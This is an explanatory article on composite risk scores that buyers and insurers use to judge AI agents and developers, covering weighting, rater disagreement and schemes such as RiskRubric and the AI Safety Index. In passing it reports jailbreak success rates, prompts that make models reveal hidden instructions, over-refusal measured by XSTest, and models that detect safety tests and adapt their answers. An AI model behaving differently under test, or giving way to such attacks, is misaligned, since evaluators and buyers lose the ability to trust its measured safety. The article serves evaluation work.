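# Composite risk scores for AI systems in procurement and insurance

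## What a composite risk score is and who uses one

A composite risk score is one number or grade that a rater computes from several measurements of risk. Lenders and investors have long used such scores to judge borrowers. Since 2024, a growing number of organisations have published them for artificial intelligence. Some rate language models, the programs behind chatbots, and some rate AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as looking up an order or paying a refund. Others rate the companies that build these products.

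Corporate buyers use the scores to decide which AI products to allow and which bid to accept. Insurers use them to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Investors, journalists and regulators also read them, often without seeing the tests they are based on.

### From a test to a decision

A retailer might want an AI agent to handle its customers' questions and refunds, along with insurance against the agent's mistakes. Two vendors have offered products, here called Agent X and Agent Y. The figures for both are hypothetical.

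A tester starts by red-teaming both agents, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or misbehave. The tester sends each agent 200 prompts designed to make it break its own rules, for instance by showing one customer another customer's address. Agent X resists 184 of them, or 92 percent, and Agent Y resists 156, or 78 percent. This percentage is an indicator, a single measured item. For another indicator, the tester tries to talk the agents into giving refunds that customers aren't owed. Agent X refuses 88 percent of the time and Agent Y 82 percent.

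Both indicators concern security, so the rater averages them into one pillar, a group of indicators scored together. Agent X gets 90 for security and Agent Y gets 80. Other tests provide the scores for the privacy and reliability pillars. Each pillar has a weight, which is its share of the total score.

| Pillar | Weight | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 40% | 90 | 80 |
| Privacy | 30% | 66 | 84 |
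| Reliability | 30% | 88 | 82 |
| **Total** | 100% | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| **Grade** (B = 80 to 89) | | B | B |

Agent X's total is 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 66 + 0.3 × 88 = 82.2. The scheme's designers had to choose the weights. No measurement can show that security deserves 40 percent and privacy 30, because a refused refund and a leaked address have no common unit.

Adding up pillar scores this way is called compensatory aggregation, because strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Agent X scores poorly on privacy but still earns a B. A buyer who wants to prevent this can set a floor, which is a minimum score that a system must reach in one area regardless of its total. A privacy floor of 70 would disqualify Agent X.

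RiskRubric, a scheme from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, scores language models in much the same way. At its launch, it ran more than 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial prompts on each model (Sima, 2025, *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*). *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes a decision close to the retailer's, in which a developer asks to put a new model into a customer-facing chatbot and the security team checks whether the model meets its thresholds for reliability and privacy. The team can then attach conditions, such as extra monitoring for a model with a low transparency score. The letter grade alone isn't enough to choose those conditions, so the team also has to check the pillar scores.

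### Passing, ranking and pricing

The simplest way to use a score is as a pass mark. Documentation for *Risk intelligence*, a tool from the security-software company Snyk, describes a rule of this kind, in which the customer picks a score and the software raises an issue when a model crosses it. How far the model is from that score makes no difference. If the retailer's pass mark is a total of 80, both agents pass.

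Ranking bids by the same score requires more precision. Agent X leads by 0.4 points and would win the contract on that basis. Each of the 200 attack prompts is worth half a point on its indicator, a quarter of a point on the security pillar and a tenth of a point on the total. If four more prompts had succeeded against Agent X, the two would have tied. A buyer who ranks bids to the decimal relies on precision that the tests may not have.

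An insurer uses the score in underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. To set the price, it needs to estimate the expected cost of claims in dollars. Suppose the insurer estimates that an agent graded B has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, and the premium has to cover that plus expenses and profit. If the true chance is 4 percent, the expected cost is $20,000 and the insurer has charged far too little, even if every B agent is safer than every C agent.

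Statisticians distinguish between a score's discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score separates those who will suffer losses from those who will not. Calibration is how closely the loss rate it implies matches the rate that occurs. Ranking bids requires discrimination. Setting a premium also requires calibration, which can be poor even in a score that discriminates well.

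Insurers have begun to tie cover to test results. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that agents that pass could get better terms, much as drivers get a discount for airbags. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents for customer support and other jobs, announced in February 2026 that its agents had gone through 5,835 tests and that the certificate had made an insurance policy possible. A certificate alone doesn't distinguish one holder from another. Underwriters can learn more from the pass and fail rates for each category of risk, which the process also produces, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article on ElevenLabs' own site.

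### A model, a system or a company

Suppose Agent X and Agent Y run on the same language model. A score for the model would be the same for both, so it wouldn't help the retailer choose between them. The agents differ in what each vendor built around the model: which customer records the agent can open, how large a refund it can pay without approval, and whether a person checks its work.

The insurer Cowbell rates how the insured organisation uses AI. It argues that two organisations can use the same model and run very different risks, if one has staff review everything the model drafts and the other lets it initiate transactions. Under this approach, the retailer would be the rated party. A shared model also exposes an insurer to accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes losses on many policies at once, because a flaw in a popular model could affect every agent that runs on it.

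A rating of the deployed system comes closest to what the retailer wants to know, provided it covers the right system. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Some schemes have a narrower scope than a whole system. AIVSS, from the security nonprofit OWASP, scores individual vulnerabilities in an agent system.

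Company ratings cover conduct and paperwork as well as products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on areas including governance and safety frameworks, which are company policies for handling severe risks. The nonprofit SaferAI rates only the frameworks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Neither rating certifies a product, and eWeek warned readers that the Index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production (*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

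A developer's grade can depend heavily on whether the score rates the company or its models, so buyers who see only one score can get very different impressions of the same developer. xAI, which develops the Grok models, came seventh of nine in the Index, with an F and a Future of Life Institute score of 0.65 out of 4.3. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grade the same nine developers with the Systemic Risk Index, which they built from models' responses to safety benchmarks. xAI came third there, with a C+. The results are compatible because a company's models can refuse dangerous requests fairly well while the company itself publishes little and plans poorly.

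### The case for a single number

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is economists' standard account of what goes wrong when buyers cannot judge quality. Its example is second-hand cars, whose owners know their faults while buyers do not. In one version of the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. Lowering the price drives out the better cars that remain, and the average car is still worth only three quarters of the new price to a buyer, so no car is sold at any price.

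AI vendors are in a position similar to the owners'. A vendor knows which attacks got through in its own testing and how often its staff had to correct the agent, while the retailer has only seen a demonstration. If retailers will pay only for average quality, a vendor that spent heavily on safeguards cannot earn the money back. Akerlof's paper also discusses institutions that counteract this problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licensing, and a trustworthy score would be another. The analogy is imperfect because vendors do not fully know how their own agents will fail, so a good tester may discover problems that neither side knew about.

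The lemons argument also doesn't show that buyers need a *single* number, because a long test report would give them credible information too. The advantage of one number is that it takes less time to read. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on 65 criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 results. That much detail is very useful to a company that wants to fix its policy, but far too much for a purchasing manager with a dozen vendors to review. Running one's own tests is more expensive still, and Sima pitches RiskRubric to security chiefs as a way to avoid that expense.

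A shared scale also lets non-specialists take part in the decision and defend it afterwards. A manager can write "we require at least a B" into a tender and point to the recorded score if something later goes wrong. This protection may be the scale's strongest attraction in practice, but it deserves some suspicion because the manager gets it whether or not the score is any good.

Evidence on how well non-specialists understand such scores is limited. Emmerson and colleagues let 21 people explore the Systemic Risk Index and then questioned them. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did *not* represent. This was a small convenience sample, and the answers record only how well people thought they understood. Still, the gap fits an older concern about composite scores. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008)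 lists ease of interpretation among their advantages and simplistic conclusions among their dangers.

### Credit, ESG and cybersecurity ratings

Other industries have lived with composite scores for decades, and their record is the best guide to how AI scores may turn out.

A credit rating is meant to measure how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch rate companies and governments with letters, from triple-A down to default. The letters form an ordinal scale, which ranks the categories without measuring the distance between them, so the step from AA to A may differ from the step from BBB to BB. A rating measures something narrow and can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repays.

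ESG ratings cover a company's environmental, social and governance record, from carbon emissions to the independence of its board. Raters differ in what they aim to measure. MSCI and Sustainalytics, two of the largest, aim to measure how much these issues threaten the company's own finances. Many people instead read the ratings as a judgment of how much good or harm the company does to the world. ESG ratings also have no equivalent of a default, which can show that a credit rating was wrong.

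Cybersecurity rating companies claim to measure how well an organisation protects itself and, by extension, how likely hackers are to get in. The best-known, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, rely mainly on outside-in scans, which use publicly observable signals and require no access to the organisation. They look for software with known flaws, expired security certificates, and machines on the organisation's network that contact criminals' servers. Purchasing departments and insurers both use the results, which makes these ratings the existing scores most similar to AI risk scores.

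### The main AI schemes

The schemes below rate different things, and their scales run in different directions. A high AIVSS score means a more severe vulnerability, whereas a high mark from RiskRubric or the AI Safety Index is favorable. The account of RiskRubric follows *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026), which also announced a second version that extends to agents and the servers that connect them to outside tools.

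| Scheme | What it rates | What goes into it | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskRubric | AI models (agents and tool servers in version 2) | Automated attacks and public information, in six pillars | 0–100 and A to F | Catteddu |
| Cowbell's AI factors | An insured organisation's use of AI | Data on its AI exposure, vulnerability and assurance | Continuously updated score | Cowbell |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent | 51 requirements, adversarial tests and an audit | Certificate, valid for 12 months | Limebear |
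| OWASP AIVSS | One vulnerability in an agent system | Technical severity, ten agent traits, exploit maturity and mitigations | 0–10, in severity bands | OWASP |
| Systemic Risk Index | AI models, also grouped by developer | 19 public benchmarks across four risks | 0–100 and A+ to F- | Emmerson and colleagues |
| SaferAI's ratings | Safety frameworks of 12 companies | 65 weighted criteria | Percentage | Stelling and colleagues |
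| AI Safety Index | Nine AI companies | 37 indicators in six domains, with grades from seven experts | Grade-point average and letter | Future of Life Institute |

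## What the scores measure

Raters of AI systems draw on four kinds of evidence: tests in which someone attacks the system, signals anyone can observe from outside, documents and questionnaires, and data from systems in daily use. Each kind leaves out something the others include, so raters who use different evidence can reach different verdicts on the same vendor, even before they choose weights.

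### Attack prompts and red-teaming

The most direct test of whether a model resists attack is to attack it, as RiskRubric does with its adversarial prompts. The AI security company Gray Swan does this on a larger scale for its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks that every model attempts. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private to keep them out of developers' training data. It also runs public red-teaming contests to collect new attacks, and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

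According to Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4 percent chance of success. If an attacker tried 50 times and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has resisted 49 versions of a trick will probably resist the next one, while a good attacker learns from each failure. Still, a rater who counts failures per attempt would publish a very different number for the same model than one who counts failures against a persistent attacker.

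The score also depends on the attackers' skill. In figures Gray Swan publishes alongside the November contest, only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers broke any model. A tester who hired a dozen unskilled red-teamers could find very few flaws and report that the product is safe.

A model may also behave better in a test than in use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's live news digest *AI safety*, OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Testing a model on its own also leaves out the product around it. Cowbell compares relying on model benchmarks alone to studying an engine's blueprint to predict whether a driver will crash.

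### Signals visible from outside

An outside-in scan needs no cooperation from the vendor. *Instantly Assess Third-Party AI Risk for Free*, from the risk-software company Kovrr, describes a catalogue in which a buyer types the name of an AI product, such as ChatGPT, and gets a risk profile with an overall rating. Kovrr breaks the rating down into areas such as the model and application, the vendor as a company, exposure to regulation, how heavily the business relies on the product, and how the business uses it. The findings behind a profile can include security certificates, hosting arrangements and known incidents.

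This is quick for a purchasing department with hundreds of vendors, and Kovrr updates the profiles continuously. But reliance and use depend on the buyer. Kovrr can't tell from outside whether a retailer will use an agent to answer questions about opening hours or to pay refunds. It acknowledges that its standard score describes the vendor in general, and that a tailored score requires information from the customer about what it runs and how.

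Incident records also omit any incident that nobody discloses. In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the company's Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty targets. Anthropic published a report, and the Future of Life Institute now lists the episode among the company's major safety incidents. A competitor that never noticed such misuse, or noticed it but did not disclose it, would have a cleaner record.

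### Documents and questionnaires

Some safeguards don't show up in a prompt test or a scan. For example, to find out who in a company has the authority to stop a release, a rater has to read the company's policies or ask.

SaferAI bases its ratings on one type of document, the safety framework. In the December 2025 edition, Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria among four equally weighted dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them and who governs the process. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. For each criterion, a framework gets 0 percent if it never mentions it, 25 percent if it partly addresses it and 75 percent if it addresses it well.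 Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, the average of its scores for identifying risks (26), analysing them (21), treating them (41) and governance (49). Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the criteria are deliberately aspirational. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 54 percent.

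Stelling and colleagues warn that the documents may not reflect practice. The score will be too low for a careful company with a thin framework and too high for one that ignores its own detailed framework. They cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Companies also get credit for having a process, whether or not it is any good. For example, a company can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

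The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent. Any company would benefit from the help of the organization that set the scoring criteria, though that doesn't make the score wrong.

Documents also go out of date. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, too late for SaferAI's assessment. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index later criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause development. SaferAI has since updated its ranking, most recently in July 2026.

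Kovrr makes the same complaint about questionnaires, which record a vendor's position at one moment and soon become outdated. Companies can also decline to answer. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to the nine developers in its Index. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, and they took the bottom four places. Responding is one of the Index's 37 indicators, and reviewers have less to give credit for when a company doesn't respond. But companies that neglect safety may also be less inclined to fill in safety surveys, so the pattern doesn't prove that not responding lowered any company's rank.

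### Data from systems in use

Live telemetry is data that software collects automatically from a running system. In July 2026, Cowbell introduced tools to collect it, called AI Connectors, and added three AI factors to the eight already in its risk rating.

The exposure factor covers which AI systems a company runs, what they can reach, how much their decisions matter, and whether a person can review, interrupt or reverse those decisions. The vulnerability factor covers how well the systems perform. Its indicators include how often they make things up, how easily attackers can manipulate them, whether they leak data, and how much they depend on outside suppliers. The assurance factor covers governance, including documentation, red-team testing, access controls and alignment with recognised standards.

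Suppose the retailer at first lets Agent X only draft refunds for staff to approve. Six months later, it lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200 by itself. The model hasn't changed, so its benchmark results and any general rating of the vendor stay the same. Cowbell's exposure factor, however, should get worse, provided the connector detects the new permission. The example illustrates Cowbell's argument that the same model carries different risks in different companies.

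Telemetry covers only the systems that a company connects, so it won't record an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot on a personal account. It also can't help the retailer choose between two agents before either is running, and it is a slow way to learn about rare disasters. An agent with a 2 percent annual chance of causing a large claim has a 98 percent chance of a year without one, and an agent with twice the risk has a 96 percent chance, so a clean year hardly distinguishes them.

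Cowbell describes its exposure factor as a measure of visibility, meaning how well a company knows what AI it runs, but says that autonomy and high-stakes decisions also increase exposure. A company that keeps a complete inventory of its powerful agents might therefore score about the same as one that keeps no inventory of its fairly harmless agents, although an insurer would want to ask them for different things. How likely this is depends on how Cowbell combines the parts. Its announcement gives no weights or scale for the factors, and no loss data.

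### Mixed evidence in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines several of these kinds of evidence. Only four of the 37 indicators in its latest edition, Summer 2026, are benchmark results. The others cover topics such as outside testing, incidents, whistleblower policies, military work and lobbying.

Seven experts grade the companies on this material. Each expert reviews the domains that suit their expertise and gives every company a letter grade in each, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades, so the domain on information sharing, with ten indicators, counts as much as the domain on existential safety, with four.

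Anthropic leads the latest edition with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral is last with 0.33.

Reviewers can choose their own weights, so they can respond to things that no benchmark covers. In the published totals, xAI's model tied with Google DeepMind's on three of the four benchmarks and beat it on the other. But xAI got an F for current harms, while Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images, including of minors. The Systemic Risk Index is based on benchmarks and does not count such reports, which is another reason xAI ranks higher there.

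The same freedom makes the grades harder to interpret. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and its reviewers disagreed on how to treat missing information. On governance, some found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

### What drives disagreement between ESG raters

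The most detailed study of why raters disagree, *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), compared six major ESG raters. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

The study distinguishes three sources of disagreement between ratings. Raters may cover different topics (scope), measure the same topic in different ways (measurement), or give topics different importance (weights). Two hypothetical ratings of Agent X differ in all three ways.

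| | Rater 1: score | Rater 1: weight | Rater 2: score | Rater 2: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 90 | 60% | 70 | 50% |
| Privacy | 66 | 40% | 66 | 30% |
| Transparency | – | – | 50 | 20% |
| **Total** | **80.4** | | **64.8** | |

The two raters' totals differ by 15.6 points. If Rater 2 drops transparency and scales up its other two weights to compensate, its total rises to 68.5, so scope accounts for 3.7 points of the gap. If it then adopts Rater 1's security score of 90, its total rises to 81.0, so measurement accounts for 12.5 points. Adopting Rater 1's weights then lowers the total to 80.4, so the difference in weights had narrowed the gap by 0.6 points. The exact split depends on the order of the steps.

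Because real raters don't label their topics so conveniently, Berg and colleagues first sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 65 categories, such as water use or labour practices, and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then found the weights that best reproduced each rater's published scores for 924 companies. A simple weighted sum explained 79 to 99 percent of the variation in those scores, depending on the rater. With all six raters' scope, measurements and weights in the same form, they could calculate how much each of the three contributed to the disagreement. In the final version of the study, they attribute 56 percent of it to measurement, 38 percent to scope and 6 percent to weights.

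If AI ratings behave like ESG ratings, how a rater measures security matters more than whether security makes up 30 or 40 percent of the total score. Two ESG raters might judge a company's labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from workers, and both would be reasonable. A rater of AI agents has at least as much choice. It can count successful attacks, check for a certificate, or ask whether the vendor has a red-teaming policy.

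The ESG raters disagreed even about matters that sound factual. Their scores correlated at 0.30 for health and safety and at 0.04 for taxes, which is almost no relationship. They tended to agree more on broad scores than on narrow ones, perhaps because some of the errors cancelled out. Raters may therefore agree least on the pillar scores, which AI buyers need when deciding what conditions to attach to a purchase.

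Part of the measurement problem was a rater effect. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others, as if the rater's overall opinion of the company had influenced each score. Berg and colleagues suggest this may happen because an analyst at a rating agency usually covers all the categories for a company rather than one category across many companies.

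The same effect could influence the AI Safety Index. Anthropic leads five of its six domains, which might mean Anthropic is better at nearly everything or that reviewers who admire one part of its work are generous about the rest. The reviewers grade all nine companies side by side within each domain, which should reduce the effect. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check.

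### How AI safety ratings compare

Stelling and colleagues rank Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 percent to 20, and briefly compare their ranking with two others. On AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard of AI developers, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5. Google DeepMind also ranked above Meta in the edition of the AI Safety Index available at the time.

SaferAI's December 2025 ratings and the Summer 2026 Index have five companies in common. Both rank Anthropic first of the five, OpenAI second and xAI last, and differ only on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement gives some support to the ranking of the leaders, though five companies are too few to establish much.

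The four benchmarks reported in the Index allow a closer comparison because they all produce composite scores for the same models. HELM Safety combines five tests on topics such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often a model properly refuses requests across 314 categories of risk. TrustLLM adds topics such as truthfulness, privacy and ethics. The Center for AI Safety's collection covers traits such as honesty under pressure and resistance to attacks on agents. The table ranks one model from each of eight developers by its published total. Meta's model had no results.

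| Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 1 | 3= | 2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3= | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3= | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4= | 6= | 5= | 6 |
| xAI | 4= | 6= | 5= | 3 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 1 | 3= | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 5 | 5= | 7 |
| Mistral | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Mistral ranks last on all four scores, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models are always in the top three. A buyer who only wanted to avoid the worst model could have used any of the scores. But three different developers take first place, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 is first on AIR-Bench and sixth on HELM Safety.

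Part of the reason may be that AIR-Bench rewards refusals, while HELM Safety includes XSTest, which measures whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness. GLM scored 0.46 out of 1 on XSTest, the lowest of the eight. A model that refused too many harmless requests would show this pattern. Excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation, though, because GLM also scored lowest on SimpleSafetyTests, another HELM component.

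Missing results also affect the rankings. The HELM average for Google's Gemini model is 0.87, but this leaves out a score of 0.00 on a test of social bias. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and drop Gemini from joint fourth to seventh. There may be a good reason to exclude it, because the test accepts only exact matches and a zero looks more like a problem with the answers' format than extreme bias. Alibaba's model has no result on the Center for AI Safety's test of attacks on agents, so its average uses the other five tests. Six of the seven models with a result did worse on that test than on the collection as a whole, so the missing result probably raises Alibaba's average.

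The scores can also contain simple errors. Gemini's printed AIR-Bench total of 0.77 cannot be an average of its scores in the benchmark's four areas, because those range from 0.81 to 0.85.

### Differences of purpose

Raters can fairly reply that they aren't trying to measure the same thing. Stelling and colleagues say that their ratings complement the others rather than contradict them. They look for explicit commitments, and Meta's framework contained more of those on risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. Other raters also count safety research, where Google DeepMind is stronger. An insurer worried about refunds and a foundation worried about human extinction should produce different rankings. Berg and colleagues call differences in scope among ESG ratings unavoidable and perhaps even desirable.

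The reply works well for scope and weights, which reflect what a rater cares about. It works much less well for measurement, the largest source of disagreement in the ESG study. If two raters both assess a company's health and safety record and reach opposite conclusions, their purposes don't explain the difference. The law firm Cadwalader quotes the study's conclusion that the raters disagreed fundamentally about the underlying data, not just about definitions.

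For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own reviewers assign the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta higher. The differences are small, and the reviewers assessed later versions of some frameworks, so this is only weak evidence that judgment affects ratings even when the scope is the same.

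A buyer with two conflicting ratings can at least find out what kind of disagreement it is. Berg and colleagues rebuilt the ESG ratings with a common scope and common weights, and the correlations between raters went up. The retailer could do a rough version of this by keeping only the pillars that both raters cover and applying its own weights. If the two ratings of Agent X are still far apart, it needs to ask each rater what it counted as a failure.

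## How weighted averages hide a weak area

The totals for Agent X and Agent Y were weighted averages of their pillar scores. In general, if *q*ₖ is the score on pillar *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight, with weights that add up to 1, the total is

*S* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … = Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ

The weights determine how much of a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another. With security at 25 percent and safety at 15, three extra points on security make up for five lost on safety. The OECD points out in its handbook on composite indicators that designers usually choose weights to express how important each area is, which is different from deciding how much of one area to trade for another. A retailer who calls privacy important probably doesn't mean that more reliable answers from the agent would make up for a few leaked addresses.

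### RiskRubric's old and new weights

RiskRubric began in September 2025 with six pillars, each with several indicators. Reavis explains that one security indicator records whether crafted prompts can make a model ignore its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions, and that a privacy indicator records whether the model gives out personal data. Version 2 calculates risk from the impact and likelihood of attacks and how often they succeed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026).

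The new version also replaces the reputation pillar with one for excessive agency, which concerns whether a system stays within its permitted scope. Catteddu says the old pillar mixed up a vendor's track record with the behavior of its model. PointGuard AI, one of the firms that will run the tests, lists privilege abuse, goal drift and authorization failures among the problems the new pillar covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) gave the launch date as the third quarter of 2026.

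The table compares the 2025 weights with the ones Catteddu announced. Models M and N and their scores are invented. The totals are plain weighted averages, without version 2's adjustments for the type of service.

| Pillar | 2025 weight | Version 2 weight | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 70 | 80 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 90 | 80 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 | 80 |
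| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 90 | 80 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 80 | 80 |
| Reputation | 5% | – | 80 | 80 |
| Excessive agency | – | 16% | 50 | 85 |
| **Total, 2025 weights** | | | **85.0** | **80.0** |
| **Total, version 2 weights** | | | **78.8** | **80.8** |

Model M leads by five points under the old weights and trails by two under the new ones, although neither model has changed. If the other five pillars keep their version 2 proportions, Model M stays ahead until the weight of the new pillar, excessive agency, reaches about 11 percent.

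RiskRubric changed its scope as well as its weights by replacing one pillar with another, and Model M is weak in the area the new pillar covers. This helps explain why the reversal is so large, when weights accounted for only 6 percent of the disagreement between ESG raters. The new order is probably better for a retailer whose agent pays refunds. If a company only wants a model to summarize documents, with no access to tools, excessive agency hardly matters and the old order may be more useful. Catteddu makes a similar point about models, agents and tool servers, whose different risks make a single set of weights hard to justify.

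A third hypothetical model scores 0 on safety and 95 on everything else. Its total is 0.85 × 95 = 80.75 under the 2025 weights, slightly higher than Model N's, and 0.84 × 95 = 79.8 under the version 2 weights. Failing a pillar completely lowers the total by at most the pillar's weight, so a model that is excellent elsewhere can fail one and still get a high total.

A pillar score can hide a weak indicator in the same way. If security had five equally weighted indicators, a model that failed every crafted-prompt test would lose 20 points on the security pillar and only four on its version 2 total. A buyer who looked at the pillar scores would see a security score of about 80 and might not look further.

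A pillar's weight also isn't a reliable guide to its influence on the ranking. Suppose every model on a list scores between 88 and 92 on security. Even with a weight of 25 percent, security can separate two models' composite scores by at most one point. If safety scores on the same list range from 40 to 95, safety can separate them by more than eight points with a weight of only 15 percent. RiskRubric seems to be in roughly this situation, because according to *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai*, safety was the pillar that varied most between models at launch.

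Version 2 adds a confidence index based on how many separate testing engines contributed to a score. A buyer can use it to judge how much testing is behind the number, but it doesn't reveal weak areas. A model could fail safety tests run by three engines and still get a total of about 80 with high confidence.

### Why better weights don't solve the problem

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that no choice of weights can rule out such results. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can read nearly every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

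Under a weighted average, one system can have a higher total than another despite scoring lower in a critical area. Lonkar calls this problem compensatory masking. It is possible with any weighted average of two or more areas, whichever area is critical, if every weight is positive and each area is scored between 0 and 1.

To prove this, suppose the critical area has weight *w*, A scores 0 there and 1 everywhere else, and B scores *b* in every area. A's total is then 1 − *w*, and B's is *b*. Because the other areas have positive weights, *w* is less than 1, so we can choose *b* between 0 and 1 − *w*. A then has the higher total, even though it scores 0 in the critical area and B scores *b*.

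The 2025 RiskRubric weights give safety 15 percent, so model A, with 0 on safety and 100 on everything else, would get 85 and beat a model that scored 84 on everything. Tripling the weight of safety to 45 percent would lower A's score to 55, but A would still beat a model that scored 54 on everything. A heavier weight makes masking less severe but can't prevent it.

The proof shows that masking can happen, but not how often. If models that resist attacks nearly always do well on safety too, the average will be a decent guide to both. Lonkar's paper contains no test results that could settle this, but some published ratings do average widely different scores. In the Systemic Risk Index, for instance, Google gets a B- for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with 60.9 out of 100. That is the average of 97.2 on HarmBench, which consists of direct requests for help with chemical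 or biological harm, and 24.6 on SOSBench, where the requests are specific enough for an answer to be of practical use. The SOSBench score would worry most buyers, but they could not infer it from the B-.

According to Lonkar, composite scores can be used to rank systems that have already met the minimum requirements, but they shouldn't be used to decide which systems meet them.

### Geometric means, minimums and floors

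Raters who want weak areas to count for more can combine the pillars differently. The next table applies four methods to the three hypothetical models, using version 2 weights where a method needs them. The floor of 60 is also hypothetical.

| Method | Safety 0, rest 95 | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 79.8 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 50 | 80 |
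| Weighted average, floor of 60 on every pillar | Fails | Fails | 80.8 |

A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The OECD handbook illustrates how this differs from an ordinary average with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 in four areas and the other scoring 6 in all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of 2.1 and the second has a geometric mean of 6.

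The geometric mean is a less thorough remedy than it looks. Model M's score of 50 on excessive agency lowers its overall score by only 1.6 points more than it would under the ordinary average. The penalty is severe only for scores near zero, where it becomes extreme. If the model with a safety score of 0 improved to 1 out of 100, which would make no practical difference, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 45.8.

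Rankings based on a geometric mean also depend on where the scale puts zero. With two equally weighted pillars, a model that scores 1 and 100 has a geometric mean of 10 and ranks below one that scores 15 on both. If 20 points are added to every score, the first model ranks higher, by 50 to 35. An ordinary average would rank the two the same way before and after. A rater who uses a geometric mean therefore has to define a score of zero, which is hard for a pillar such as transparency.

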